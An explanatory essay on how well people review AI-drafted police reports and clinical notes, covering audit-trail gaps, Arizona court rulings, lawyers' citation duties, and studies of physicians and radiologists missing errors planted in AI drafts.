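Suppose a report says a driver "made a threatening gesture" (an example EFF uses), and the driver denies it. The officer might have described the gesture aloud at the scene, typed it in before the software wrote the draft, or added it while editing. The software might have invented it or turned a neutral remark into a threat. An audit trail would need several records to distinguish these possibilities.

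| Record | What it would show | Does California require it? | Does Draft One keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which footage the software used | Where to check what people said and did | Yes | Yes |
| The officer's typed or dictated notes | Whether the officer supplied the phrase before the draft | No | No, only that the officer gave some |
| The first machine draft | Whether the phrase was there before editing | Yes | Only if the department turns this on |
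| Edited versions, with names and times | Who added or changed the phrase, and when | No | No |
| The model version and its instructions | Whether the vendor's choices might explain the phrase | No | Not among the log entries Axon describes |

If the phrase is missing from the first draft but appears in the final report, a person probably added it. If it appears in both and nobody says anything like it in the recording, either the officer typed it in beforehand or the software made it up. These explanations have very different implications for the officer's honesty, but neither the records California requires nor those Draft One keeps would show which is true.

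California's definition of a first draft leaves another gap. An officer can add details after seeing a draft and have the software write a new one. The law covers only the initial draft, so a phrase the software added in the second could look like the officer's edit. An earlier version of the bill would have required agencies to keep every draft.

Stored drafts can contain private information about victims and bystanders, and more records mean more work for the prosecutors who have to disclose them. But text takes up very little space compared with the body-camera video that departments already store. Privacy is a better reason to limit who can read the drafts than to delete them.

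Even a complete audit trail would show only where a sentence came from, not whether it is true, because officers and the software can both write true or false sentences.

### Prosecutors and courts in late 2026

In November 2026, a court in Maricopa County, Arizona, refused to treat an officer's signature as enough. A state trooper had arrested a man on October 29 on suspicion of drunk driving. The report described the smell of alcohol, open containers and six out of six signs of intoxication in roadside tests. It ended with a disclosure that the officer had used Truleo AI, another drafting tool, and that all the facts came from the officer's account.

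Court commissioner Daniel Fenzel released a DUI suspect. *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) reports that Fenzel couldn't "meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written some or all of the allegations, so he couldn't determine probable cause, the minimum evidence needed to hold someone. The release order didn't end the case.

In ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026), a department representative replied that the trooper remains the author, must check the draft against body-camera footage, and needs a supervisor's review before the report becomes official. These rules are sensible, but Fenzel had only the finished report and its disclosure, which didn't show whether the trooper had followed them.

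The same commissioner criticised a Draft One report later that month, after an arrest in Gilbert, Arizona. According to The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026), he found no probable cause for the felony charge because the report lacked evidence that the alleged victim feared imminent injury, rather than because of the AI use. He found probable cause for two lesser charges, but gave the evidence limited weight because he knew so little about what the AI had contributed.

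By default, Draft One does not draft reports about arrests or felonies. For the Gilbert report, either the department had changed that setting or the officer had described the incident differently to the software, and Axon's log would show which.

County prosecutors had already responded to the first ruling by emailing police agencies about disclosures, according to *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026). In the November 10 email, they offered a template but admitted they didn't know exactly what judges wanted. The template has the officer say that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" for matters such as grammar, organisation and clarity, and that all the facts came from the officer's investigation.

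An officer who used AI to tidy up their own writing could truthfully sign that statement. But it poorly describes Draft One, which selects what to include from a recording and writes the whole first version. If courts give less weight to reports with honest disclosures, officers also have a reason to disclose as little as possible. A disclosure that identified the AI's first draft and where to find it would be more useful to a judge than a general assurance.

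Other prosecutors disagree about whether to accept such reports. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuses all police narratives produced with AI, although it hopes to rely on them in the near future. In Wayne County, Michigan, prosecutor Kym Worthy has warned police chiefs that AI errors could jeopardise cases, and is writing a policy.

### How departments and vendors reply

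Police departments continue to adopt the software. *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026) describes a small but growing number of users in that state. *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports* (McWhinney, 2026) reports that the department asked vendors for information in July 2026. Departments often say the software saves time, though the measured savings are doubtful.

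Blake (2026) reports in *Will MPD use generative artificial intelligence?* that Milwaukee's police published a policy on generative AI in January 2026, before using it. Under the policy, staff must treat AI-written material as a draft, check its accuracy and disclose that they used AI. Amanda Merkwae of the ACLU of Wisconsin still worries about transcription errors, invented content and bias. The rules would help if officers carried out the checks, but critics doubt that they will.

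Ron Wiles, who directs Michigan's association of police chiefs, takes a middle position. He thinks departments can use AI as a tool if officers take the time to vet each report. This is a fair statement of the case for draft-and-review, but reliability then depends on time that a short-staffed department may not give its officers.

Axon warns officers in its guide that "it is YOUR responsibility to carefully review the draft" and that nobody should assume it is complete or accurate. This is good advice, but it also shows the imbalance critics object to, since the company controls the software and the officer accepts responsibility for its output.

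Axon gives a different reply about Form One, a newer product that fills in police forms. Officers in Lafayette complained that it got names and number plates wrong even when people said them clearly on camera. According to Techdirt, Axon said that Lafayette had early access to a tool still in development. That may explain the errors, but officers testing the tool still have to sign real reports.

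### Lawyers already had a duty to check

Lawyers had a formal duty to check court filings long before AI could draft them. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. A lawyer who cites a nonexistent case can't meet that standard by saying that AI produced the citation.

In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted cases that ChatGPT had invented and then stood by them. The incident was widely publicized, but two years later the staff of two federal judges still missed invented citations, and the judges had to correct their own documents.

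These failures show that a clear duty and a personal penalty can't guarantee even a simple check. The duty may still be useful, though. Fear of punishment may have led many other lawyers to check their citations, and filings in which every case is real don't make the news.

Invented citations are also among the easiest errors to catch. Anyone can search for a cited case, and the opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to. Errors in a police report can be harder to catch, because the officer and the defendant may be the only witnesses. If the draft distorts what happened and the recording doesn't settle it, the defendant's word may be the only evidence against a signed report.

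### What medical law settles

In medicine, ordinary negligence law partly settles who is liable for an error in an AI-drafted note. A patient who sues must generally show that the clinician failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused harm. Approving a note is the clinician's own act, so a doctor who signs off on the wrong dose is unlikely to escape responsibility just because an ambient scribe wrote it. The hospital may also be liable, either for its employee's negligence or for its own failure to introduce the software safely.

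The law is much less clear about what counts as reasonable care when reviewing a machine's draft, such as whether a doctor must replay the recording or can just read the note. Atiku's study of official documents found that they leave this open. A court could decide it after a patient is harmed, but doctors have to decide how closely to read their notes before then. It's also unclear how the doctor, hospital and vendor would share the cost of such harm. Their contracts may matter as much as general law.

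Liability gives only a rough incentive to find errors. If a wrong statement stays in a record without causing provable harm, nobody has to pay for it, even though it may mislead another doctor years later. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett argue for no-fault compensation, which an injured patient could receive without proving that a particular person was to blame. This would separate compensating the patient from judging the clinician's review. The hospital would still have to find out why the error wasn't caught.

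### Deciding who controls what

If a signature isn't enough, an organisation has to decide who else can intervene, and when. Ozturk and Hartzel (2026), in *Beyond the Principle*, studied eight organisations that use generative AI and found three arrangements:

- AI recommends, and the person using it verifies the output.
- People do the core work, and AI contributes at set points.
- AI carries out a series of steps, while people supervise at certain stages and handle exceptions.

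Draft One and most ambient scribes belong to the first group. A radiologist who confirms every finding before a model drafts the conclusion is closer to the second. The system for medication instructions that sends only some texts to a human reviewer resembles the third.

Ozturk and Hartzel link the choice of oversight to six characteristics of the task and argue that applying the same kind everywhere fails. For example, a police department might reasonably let an officer approve a draft about a stolen bicycle but require the officer to write the first account of a shooting. Their study is qualitative and describes what organisations consider workable, so it can't show which arrangement leaves the fewest errors.

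Finding that out requires checking a sample of signed documents against the evidence. Police departments can often do this because they still have the recording, whereas many clinics delete theirs. A reviewer who hadn't seen the report could watch the footage, list the important facts, and compare the list with what the officer signed.

The sample doesn't have to be huge. If a department checked 200 randomly chosen reports and found 10 with a serious error, the true rate would probably be between about 2% and 9%. If it found none, the rate would probably be below 1.5%. The department could run the same check on reports that officers wrote without AI, to see whether the software had made the signed record better or worse.

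## Do experts catch the errors in machine drafts?

Checking signed reports against the evidence shows how many errors survived, but not how many the reviewer caught, because nobody counted the errors in the drafts. Researchers can solve this problem by planting errors in drafts and asking professionals to edit them. They know *d*, the share of drafts with a serious error, in advance and can measure *m*, the share that reviewers miss.

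### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

Joshua Biro and colleagues published the most direct experiment of this kind in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. In a simulation, 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites around Baltimore and Washington each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' online messages, editing them as they saw fit before submitting them.

Four of the 18 drafts contained an error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*:

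- One had a typo in the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One gave general advice about stomach viruses when a child had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that needs urgent treatment.

On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Each error got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and the ketoacidosis error got past 15. Only one physician corrected all four errors, which is roughly what we would expect at that miss rate. Someone with a one-in-three chance of catching each error would catch all four about once in 81 attempts.

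Between 35% and 45% of the physicians, or seven to nine people, sent each faulty draft unchanged. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four edited each faulty draft and still left the error in. The clinical reference service epocrates describes the errors as "insufficiently addressed", so some of these physicians may have noticed a problem without fully fixing it.

Four of the 18 drafts (22%, *d* in the earlier formula) contained a planted error, and physicians left about 67% of those errors uncorrected (*m*). About 15% of the replies therefore went out with a planted error, or nearly three of each physician's 18. Primary care physicians receive almost 50 messages a day, so a real inbox could be more tiring than the simulation.

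In a survey afterwards, 90% of the 20 physicians called the drafts trustworthy, 75% called them safe to use and 70% called them accurate, according to PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. So at least four physicians called the drafts trustworthy without agreeing that they were accurate. The favourable ratings had some basis, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error. But the ratings can't show whether trust caused physicians to miss errors, because only two physicians didn't call the drafts trustworthy, too few for a comparison.

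### Was it automation bias?

Biro and Ratwani, in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, offer several explanations for the misses. One is automation bias, and another is complacency, since people tend to monitor a system less closely as it becomes more reliable. The physicians may also have been less critical of drafts that agreed with what they expected, or may have struggled to think of a less likely diagnosis once the draft had suggested a common one.

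These explanations are all plausible, but the experiment can't distinguish between them or show how much the drafts contributed to the mistakes. All 20 physicians received drafts, and PcMed Project's account of the method describes no group that wrote its own replies, so it's unknown how many physicians would have made the same mistakes unaided.

The draft's influence probably differed between the four errors. A physician who hadn't heard about a change in vaccination advice would have given the old advice with or without a draft. Missing a typo is an ordinary proofreading failure that people also make in their own writing. Automation bias is a more plausible explanation for missing the blood clot and the ketoacidosis, because a physician reading the patient's message without a draft might well have thought of an emergency, though some wouldn't have. If eight of 20 physicians writing from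 scratch had also failed to suspect ketoacidosis, the draft would account for about seven of the 15 misses.

In a mammogram study described by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), radiologists using AI detected 39% of the cancers that the AI missed, while radiologists working alone detected 71%. The radiologists with AI therefore missed 61% of these cancers, but judging by the unaided group, they would have missed 29% even without it.

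Even a comparison group working without AI drafts wouldn't show whether physicians deferred because of automation bias or anchoring, since they might have deferred just as much to a reply drafted by a nurse or a colleague. People also miss errors in text that no language model wrote, as doctors did in notes they dictated in 2016.

Biro's result is good evidence that reviewers can miss most of the serious errors in AI drafts, but much weaker evidence about why they miss them. The reason affects the remedy, since a warning might help physicians who trust machines too much but would do little for those who don't know the current vaccination advice.

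### Editing without knowing the author

To control for trust, the New York study by Small and colleagues didn't tell its ten residents (trainee doctors) whether a physician or a language model had drafted each hospital summary. The residents had three minutes to improve each one. Even so, the edited AI summaries were more complete but slightly worse on invented content.

The residents changed the AI drafts less, with an average share edited of 31.5%, against 44.8% for physicians' drafts.

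| Average per summary | AI draft | Physician's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Length before editing | 282 words | 226 words |
| Length after editing | 237 words | 207 words |
| Share edited | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Characters added | 197 | 359 |
| Characters removed | 396 | 422 |

Small and colleagues take the lower share edited as a sign that the AI drafts were better. The residents had to add much more to the physicians' summaries, which supports this view and fits the finding that the AI versions were more complete. But an editor fixes an invented statement by deleting or replacing it, and the residents removed about the same amount of text from both kinds of draft. The lower share edited is therefore little evidence of how well they checked the AI drafts for invented statements.

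The residents weren't told which drafts came from a machine, so if the blinding worked, trust in a machine can't explain why more invented content remained in the AI summaries. However, the researchers acknowledge that the residents may have recognised the AI's style, which could have raised or lowered some residents' trust in those drafts.

Readers can also edit AI text more lightly even when it isn't labeled. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) gave people with relevant expertise a scientific abstract to edit, with pay that rewarded edits good enough to get it accepted. Some abstracts came from a language model and others from people, and only some participants were told which. Those who weren't told made fewer edits to the AI abstracts, often because they found them more readable. New York's residents may have responded to the same readability.

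That still leaves two explanations for the extra invented content. The AI drafts may have contained more of it before editing, or the residents may have checked them less well. Suppose 100 AI drafts start with ten invented statements, 100 physicians' drafts start with five, and the residents miss 40% of each. Four invented statements would remain in the AI summaries and two in the physicians'. The result would be the same if both sets started with five and the residents missed 80% of those in the AI drafts and 40% of those in the physicians'. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody counted the invented statements before the residents edited the drafts.

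Worse drafts are at least a plausible explanation. In the San Francisco comparison, unedited AI narratives contained more errors than physicians' narratives, and the New York software had a particular weakness with the order of events. It worked through the record in stages:

1. GPT-3.5 summarised each note longer than 500 characters.
2. GPT-4 combined these into a summary for each day.
3. GPT-4 then summarised what had changed between one day and the next.
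4. The model wrote the final draft mainly from the admission note's summary, the first day's summary and the list of daily changes.

If an early summary didn't make clear whether an antibiotic was started before or after a scan, the order couldn't be recovered in the final stage. The senior physicians attributed many of the apparent fabrications to awkward wording and mistakes about the order of events. These were 2023 models, so we can infer little about current drafts from this particular weakness.

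Small and colleagues call their result the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now. It does show that errors can survive a hurried edit. But the difference was small, and the two senior physicians who judged each pair of summaries gave exactly the same rating only 26% to 47% of the time, depending on the quality they were judging. The analysis also treated all 200 ratings as independent, although each pair received two, so it may make the difference look more certain than it is.

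### Radiologists with and without a draft

An earlier radiology experiment had both planted errors and a comparison group without AI drafts, a combination that is hard to find. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), one qualified radiologist and two trainees reported on 20 chest CT scans. Each reader edited a simulated AI draft for half of the scans and the standard template, which describes a normal chest, for the other half. The scans were split into two matched sets, and readers differed in which set came with AI drafts, so each scan had reports of both kinds.

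GPT-4 made the simulated drafts by inserting findings from the scans' original reports into the template. For half of the cases, the researchers had it introduce one to three errors, such as a false or missing finding. An experienced radiologist then checked the signed reports for clinically significant errors.

| | With an AI draft | With the normal template |
|---|---|---|
| Signed reports | 30 | 29 |
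| Clinically significant errors per report | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Median reporting time | 435 s | 573 s |

The drafts saved time without an obvious loss of accuracy. But the error rates correspond to about 8 errors with the drafts and 11 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also compared the template separately with drafts that had planted errors and drafts that didn't. They found no significant difference in either case, but each group of drafts had only about 15 reports. A study this small could miss a substantial amount of automation bias.

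The comparison also favours the drafts. When GPT-4 hadn't inserted an error, the draft's findings came from a real radiologist's report, so readers often started from a correct answer. A model that read the scan itself would make different and probably more varied mistakes. The readers without a draft began with text that called every part of the chest normal, so if they overlooked an abnormality, their report wrongly called that part normal.

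The study doesn't report how many of the planted errors the readers removed, so it can't provide a value for *m*. Several researchers worked part-time for a radiology AI company, and one co-founded it. The team describes the study as a pilot and calls for a larger trial with real AI drafts.

A more recent study, *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, tested real drafts. It compared junior radiologists who could edit AI drafts with others who wrote their own reports on the same patients' X-rays. The reports with AI drafts scored higher for quality (4.36 against 4.12), a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. A senior radiologist reviewed and finalised every report before clinical use.

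That is good evidence that drafts can help junior radiologists overall. But the researchers planted no errors, so the average mixes cases where the draft helped and any where it misled the reader. Suppose that 95 of 100 drafts are sound and each raises the score by 0.3, while five are wrong and each lowers it by 0.7. The average would still rise by 0.25, about as much as it did in the study. A hospital might reasonably accept that trade-off, but it would need to know what happened in the five cases with wrong drafts.

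### Invented content and missing content

Experiments with people don't clearly show that missing content is harder to catch than incorrect content, even though it leaves nothing on the page to question. Fox and colleagues point out that Biro's physicians caught omissions at about the same rate as objective errors, and suggest that difficulty catching omissions may be specific to language models checking a text.

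Four drafts are too few to support much of a conclusion, and the omissions in them were unusual. The reply about the sick child left out ketoacidosis but also offered stomach viruses as an explanation, which gave the physician a doubtful statement to react to. The physician also had the patient's message, which included the symptoms, and so didn't have to rely on memory.

The experiment by Bedi and colleagues allows a rough comparison of omissions and invented content in longer texts, using errors the AI itself had made. Without automatic flags, the three clinicians identified about half of the important omissions and removed or rewrote 47% of the sentences with invented content. The researchers measured different actions, though. They judged invented content by what clinicians changed in the summary, but for omissions clinicians only had to highlight the missing facts in the source, which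 doesn't add them to the summary.

The average for omissions also combines very different results, since one clinician found 70%, another 63% and the third only 20%. They highlighted about 33 sentences per review, and only about 15% of these matched the reference list of omissions, which a language model had produced. Perhaps the clinicians highlighted too much, or perhaps the model's list reflected a different standard of importance from theirs. A figure such as "half of omissions found" therefore depends heavily on who decides what counts as an omission. The three clinicians also co-authored the study.

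Reviewers may do better if they know the source very well. Biro and Ratwani describe a simulation in which two commercial AI scribes drafted 44 notes from scripted visits. The researchers found 127 errors, and omissions were the most common kind. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* reports that the medical residents who looked for the errors had also read the doctor's part in the scripted visits. They had the conversation fresh in mind and, unlike most doctors at the end of a clinic, had been asked to search for mistakes. These counts don't show how many errors they missed.

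It is much clearer that software has more trouble with omissions than with other errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best single system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. The test didn't count false alarms, so a system could have scored well by flagging a lot of sound text. Still, the seven missed deletions suggest that adding more AI checkers won't necessarily catch missing content.

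People who write without AI also often leave out a lot. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies of all grades. Their standard was strict, since a concise note can reasonably leave out some of what the patient said. But if researchers count the omissions left in edited AI drafts and not those in unaided notes, they could blame the drafts for something that doctors already do.

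### An experiment to isolate automation bias

A better experiment would give three groups of physicians the same cases. One group would write without a draft, another would edit a draft they believed a colleague had written, and the third would edit the same draft labeled as AI-written. The researchers would have to mislead some participants about who wrote the draft and tell them the truth afterwards.

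The main measure should be whether the final text contains the fault, because physicians who write without a draft have no planted error to correct. In the ketoacidosis case, for example, the researchers would count the replies that failed to tell the family to seek urgent care. This table gives three invented sets of results, all of which would look much like Biro's if the last group had been the only one to take part.

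| No draft | "Colleague's" draft | "AI" draft | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% fail | 74% fail | 75% fail | The case is hard, and the draft makes little difference |
| 30% fail | 73% fail | 75% fail | Physicians anchor on any draft |
| 30% fail | 45% fail | 75% fail | Physicians anchor somewhat, and defer more to a machine |

Only the last pattern would be strong evidence of automation bias. The AI label might make people more careful. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion from AI than one from a person.

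Hazra and colleagues' experiment comes close to this design because it varied both who wrote the abstracts and whether participants knew. Telling participants that a person had written an abstract led them to edit it less, which is the main reason the gap between the two kinds of text narrowed. Telling them that AI had written one made little difference. The study measured editing and acceptance, but the researchers planted no factual errors. Participants also never saw AI text labeled as human or human text labeled as AI.

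Each case should have three drafts: one correct, one with an invented statement and one with a missing fact. Each physician should see only one of them. Researchers could then compare the two kinds of error in the same case and at the same severity. Reviewers sometimes "fix" things that were right, so the correct draft would give a value for *a*, the errors that reviewers add themselves, which most of these studies don't report.

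Realistic error rates are harder to arrange, which matters because readers who keep finding errors have a reason to stay alert. Biro's study planted errors in 22% of the drafts its physicians reviewed, and Acosta's planted them in half of the drafts its radiologists reviewed, whereas doctors at Davis reported errors in the top two grades of severity in about 5% of drafts.

An experiment in *Counting the Bandages (2026)* shows how this could affect results. An AI model checked drafts for wrong financial figures and could look up the true ones. When told the real error rate, it checked more as the rate rose. It caught 32% of the faulty drafts with one lookup per draft, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. This is not direct evidence about people, but if they respond in a similar way, an experiment with too many errors will make reviewers look more careful than they are in daily work.

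Experiments with low error rates need many more drafts, which may be why researchers avoid them. Each group editing drafts would need to review about 160 faulty ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between missing 70% of errors and missing 55%. At Biro's error rate, that requires 720 drafts per group, or 18 physicians reading 40 each, compared with 3,200 drafts and 80 physicians at a 5% rate. The true numbers would be somewhat higher because decisions by the same physician tend to be similar. The group without drafts could be smaller because it would need to write up only the cases with a planted error and enough others to disguise them.

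The software should also record whether each physician opened the source record before approving the text. Skitka's students erred mostly because they didn't look at the gauges, and a physician who never opens the record has a different problem from one who reads it and still accepts the draft. Giving half of each group twice as long would help show whether physicians miss errors because they are rushed or because they defer to the draft. If the extra time reduced misses by a similar amount under both labels, but physicians still missed more errors under the AI label, lack of time couldn't be the whole explanation.

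## What does light editing in daily use mean?

Hospitals can easily count how much of each draft their doctors keep, but they rarely plant errors to test whether the doctors catch them. The count is ambiguous because a doctor who signs a note without changing a word may have received a good draft or may not have read it.

*KnowBench* (2026) takes the hopeful view that light editing means the draft was good, and proposes scoring clinical AI systems by the proportion of each draft that clinicians keep. It argues that clinicians have good reason to correct any errors because they sign the text into a legal record. Machine translation researchers already measure quality by how much a person has to correct. But a doctor checking a scribe's note may have only her memory of the visit to check it against, whereas a translator can see the original sentence.

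Taylor and colleagues are more concerned that light editing may mean doctors have become less vigilant. They suggest that hospitals track the share of notes nobody edits, because a change could be an early sign of this.

### One word against a paragraph

The amount of editing can't settle this dispute. Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), gives an example in her workshop slides, *AI and the Clinical Note* (2026). A patient had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, and they decided to stop it, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus."

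In a 2,000-character note, correcting a wrong instruction by changing "Continue" to "Stop" makes the share edited 0.35%. Moving a 300-character paragraph of family history from the top to the bottom makes it about 30%, even though the wrong instruction is still there.

Many important edits are small. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined 200 edited notes and counted about nine word-level changes in each. Of the edited passages, 40% involved tests, procedures or orders and 27% involved medication. In one example, "Keppra one pump" twice a day became "Keppra 500 mg". In another, "due to" became "likely due to", which could stop the next doctor from treating a guess as a diagnosis.

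Other edits just tidy the text. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) compared drafts with final notes and found that clinicians mostly deleted, merged and reorganised material. Editing habits varied between clinicians, so one doctor could change a large share of a draft while another changed only a small share of the same draft.

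### Drafted replies to patients

Several hospitals have logged what staff do with drafted replies to patients' online messages. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies. In three tests on live messages, staff used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. A follow-up to the 17.5% test added nurses, and use rose to 35.8%.

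In that test, staff used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. This appears to be a share of all drafts, most of which nobody used, so the share among used drafts would be higher. Staff seem to have ignored many drafts they didn't want, and those drafts would not appear in a log of edits to used drafts.

The drafts didn't make replying faster. In one of the studies Hu and colleagues reviewed, physicians spent more time reading and no less time replying. Another study found no change in reading or reply time, although staff reported less exhaustion.

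The Dutch study *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) examined 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a university hospital over 16 weeks in 2024. The clinicians saw each patient's message beside a GPT-4 draft and chose whether to start from the draft or a blank page. They chose the draft for 58% of replies, but replaced nearly all of it in more than half of those. Some may have selected the draft by accident. Only 227 replies, about a quarter of the total, kept more than a tenth of the draft's wording.

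| | Kept more than a tenth of the draft | Started from a blank page |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 227 | 390 |
| Time before starting the reply | 53 s | 34 s |
| Time writing or editing | 74 s | 88 s |
| Total time | 153 s | 157 s |

Clinicians who used the draft took 19 seconds longer to start but wrote for 14 seconds less. Replies that started from a draft were also longer, at 54 words compared with 34 for those that didn't. Nineteen seconds is roughly enough to read 54 words once, but leaves little time to look anything up. The times for the two stages don't add up to the totals, probably because they are medians.

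In the 227 replies, clinicians changed about 18% of the words. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues take the pattern of use as a sign of safety, but they measured only use, wording and time, and didn't check the replies for errors.

### What the Dartmouth analysis compared

For *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, a Dartmouth study, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) collected 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors and used about 144,000 of them to train models. They tested the drafts on three sets of 100 to 300 messages. They compared the drafts with replies that paid clinicians wrote for two of the sets, and with replies that clinicians had actually sent for the third. They didn't watch anyone edit a draft. In July 2026, Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* described the study as an analysis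 of 146,000 conversations, but that figure includes the training data.

Instead, they estimated the editing with software that split the clinician's reply into sentences and looked for the content of each one in the draft. The software then counted what a clinician would have to add and delete to turn the draft into the reply. By this measure, the best models would save 25% to 26% of the editing.

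Using another clinician's reply as a draft would have saved only 24%. Doctors answer the same message so differently that even a colleague's competent reply would need heavy editing. The amount of editing therefore doesn't prove whether a draft was good or bad.

The estimate also assumes that the clinician ends up with the reply she would have written alone. One patient in the study, a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux, wrote that she still felt nauseous. The AI draft suggested changing her diet, while the physician's reply asked whether she could be pregnant. A physician who started from that draft might never think to ask about pregnancy, and the log would record a light edit.

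When the smaller models had no extra guidance or training, 2% of their drafts included questions about symptoms, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies.

The Dutch clinicians changed far fewer words than the Dartmouth estimate suggests. They may have kept only the drafts that suited them or accepted replies they wouldn't have written. The two studies used different software and different measures, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

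### Logs from ambient scribes

In the Davis pilot, physicians left 143 of 960 AI-drafted notes (14.9%) unedited. Bala (2026), in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, treats this as a sign that doctors are paying less attention. But when Davis physicians rated 356 drafts, they found nothing wrong with 68% of them. If physicians had caught every error and changed nothing else, about two thirds of the notes would have gone out unedited, well above the 15% that did.

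It would be more useful to know how many of the untouched notes contained a serious error. Taylor and colleagues are still comparing the physicians' ratings with the edit logs.

The Davis figures also show that doctors can edit heavily without reporting errors. The ear, nose and throat doctors reported no errors in the 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in their 21 notes with edit logs, compared with 8.3% in family practice. The average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

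British GPs also vary in how much they edit. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 current users of AI scribes, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of their notes. Yet 41% said they corrected nearly all of their notes, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. These are the doctors' own estimates, and some of the corrections were probably stylistic.

Time logs are just as ambiguous. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* compared notes that 164 emergency clinicians wrote with and without AI. Their median editing time was 19.2 minutes with AI and 18.4 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all the notes in the study, those written with AI needed 722 fewer typed characters. The clinicians may have used the time they saved on typing to read the drafts more closely, but a log of active minutes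 can't confirm it.

*Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* timed documentation for 68 orthopaedic visits. Editing an AI draft took an average of 66 seconds in the morning and 45 in the afternoon, a drop of about a third. Writing a note without AI took only 9% less time in the afternoon. Tired doctors may have skimmed the drafts, or the afternoon drafts may have needed fewer changes.

### Training models on clinicians' edits

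Vendors can also use edits to train their models, since a correction shows where a draft fell short. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 visits documented with a commercial scribe and estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's source material didn't support. The two lead researchers did the work as interns at Abridge, which sells a scribe.

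These changes may be correct. A doctor might add swollen ankles that she saw but didn't mention aloud, or a test result that arrived after the visit. But a model trained to produce such details from the recording alone can only make them up.

Real edits are private, so the researchers simulated them. They had GPT-5.5 revise AI-written hospital summaries to match the summaries clinicians had written for the same patients, then trained three small models on the results. The trained models covered more of what clinicians had included but also added more unsupported content. On a scale from 1 to 5, one model's average accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94.

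Removing the unsupported edits before training largely prevented this. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients, and in eight cases they judged the original model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on unfiltered edits. The model trained on the filtered edits did as well as the original or better in nine.

The 45% figure is also a reason for a hospital to look at doctors who never edit. If many notes need something that isn't in the recording, a doctor who adds nothing may be saying every finding aloud, or may be leaving some out. The figure includes changes of judgment and preference as well as new facts, so a hospital can't use it to predict how many additions to expect.

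Filtering edits cannot catch an error that nobody corrected, because there is no edit to examine. If a doctor signs a note that wrongly says "Continue tacrolimus", the training data will include that instruction as approved text for the visit. If 5% of drafts contained a serious error and doctors missed two thirds of those errors, about one signed note in 30 would train the model on a serious error.

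Doctors are also more likely to remove absurd errors than plausible ones. A model trained on signed notes could therefore learn to avoid the errors doctors notice and keep making the ones they miss. This is a prediction, which a vendor could test by planting uncorrected errors in the training notes.

### How errors spread after signing

A missed error can also reach other documents. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, point out that staff copy signed notes into later ones, summarise them in referrals and use them for orders and billing. If a note leaves out a patient's breathlessness, the next doctor may not know that anyone discussed it. Sorin and Klang want studies to follow errors through these later documents.

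John Lee, an emergency physician who spoke at the same workshop as Yazdany, calls the result "laundered history". In his slides, he warns that the next AI summary will treat an error as confirmed.

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested how often this happens. They took the records of 300 hospital admissions from before AI drafting and chose diagnoses that did not appear in them. One model rewrote a passage of each record in neutral terms as a control, then added the diagnosis to the same passage as an unconfirmed possibility. A second model summarised both versions, so any difference between the summaries came from the added diagnosis rather than the rewriting.

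The diagnosis carried over into the summary in 24.6% of cases when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was unrelated, though chance could explain the difference. Rates for five other summarising models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%.

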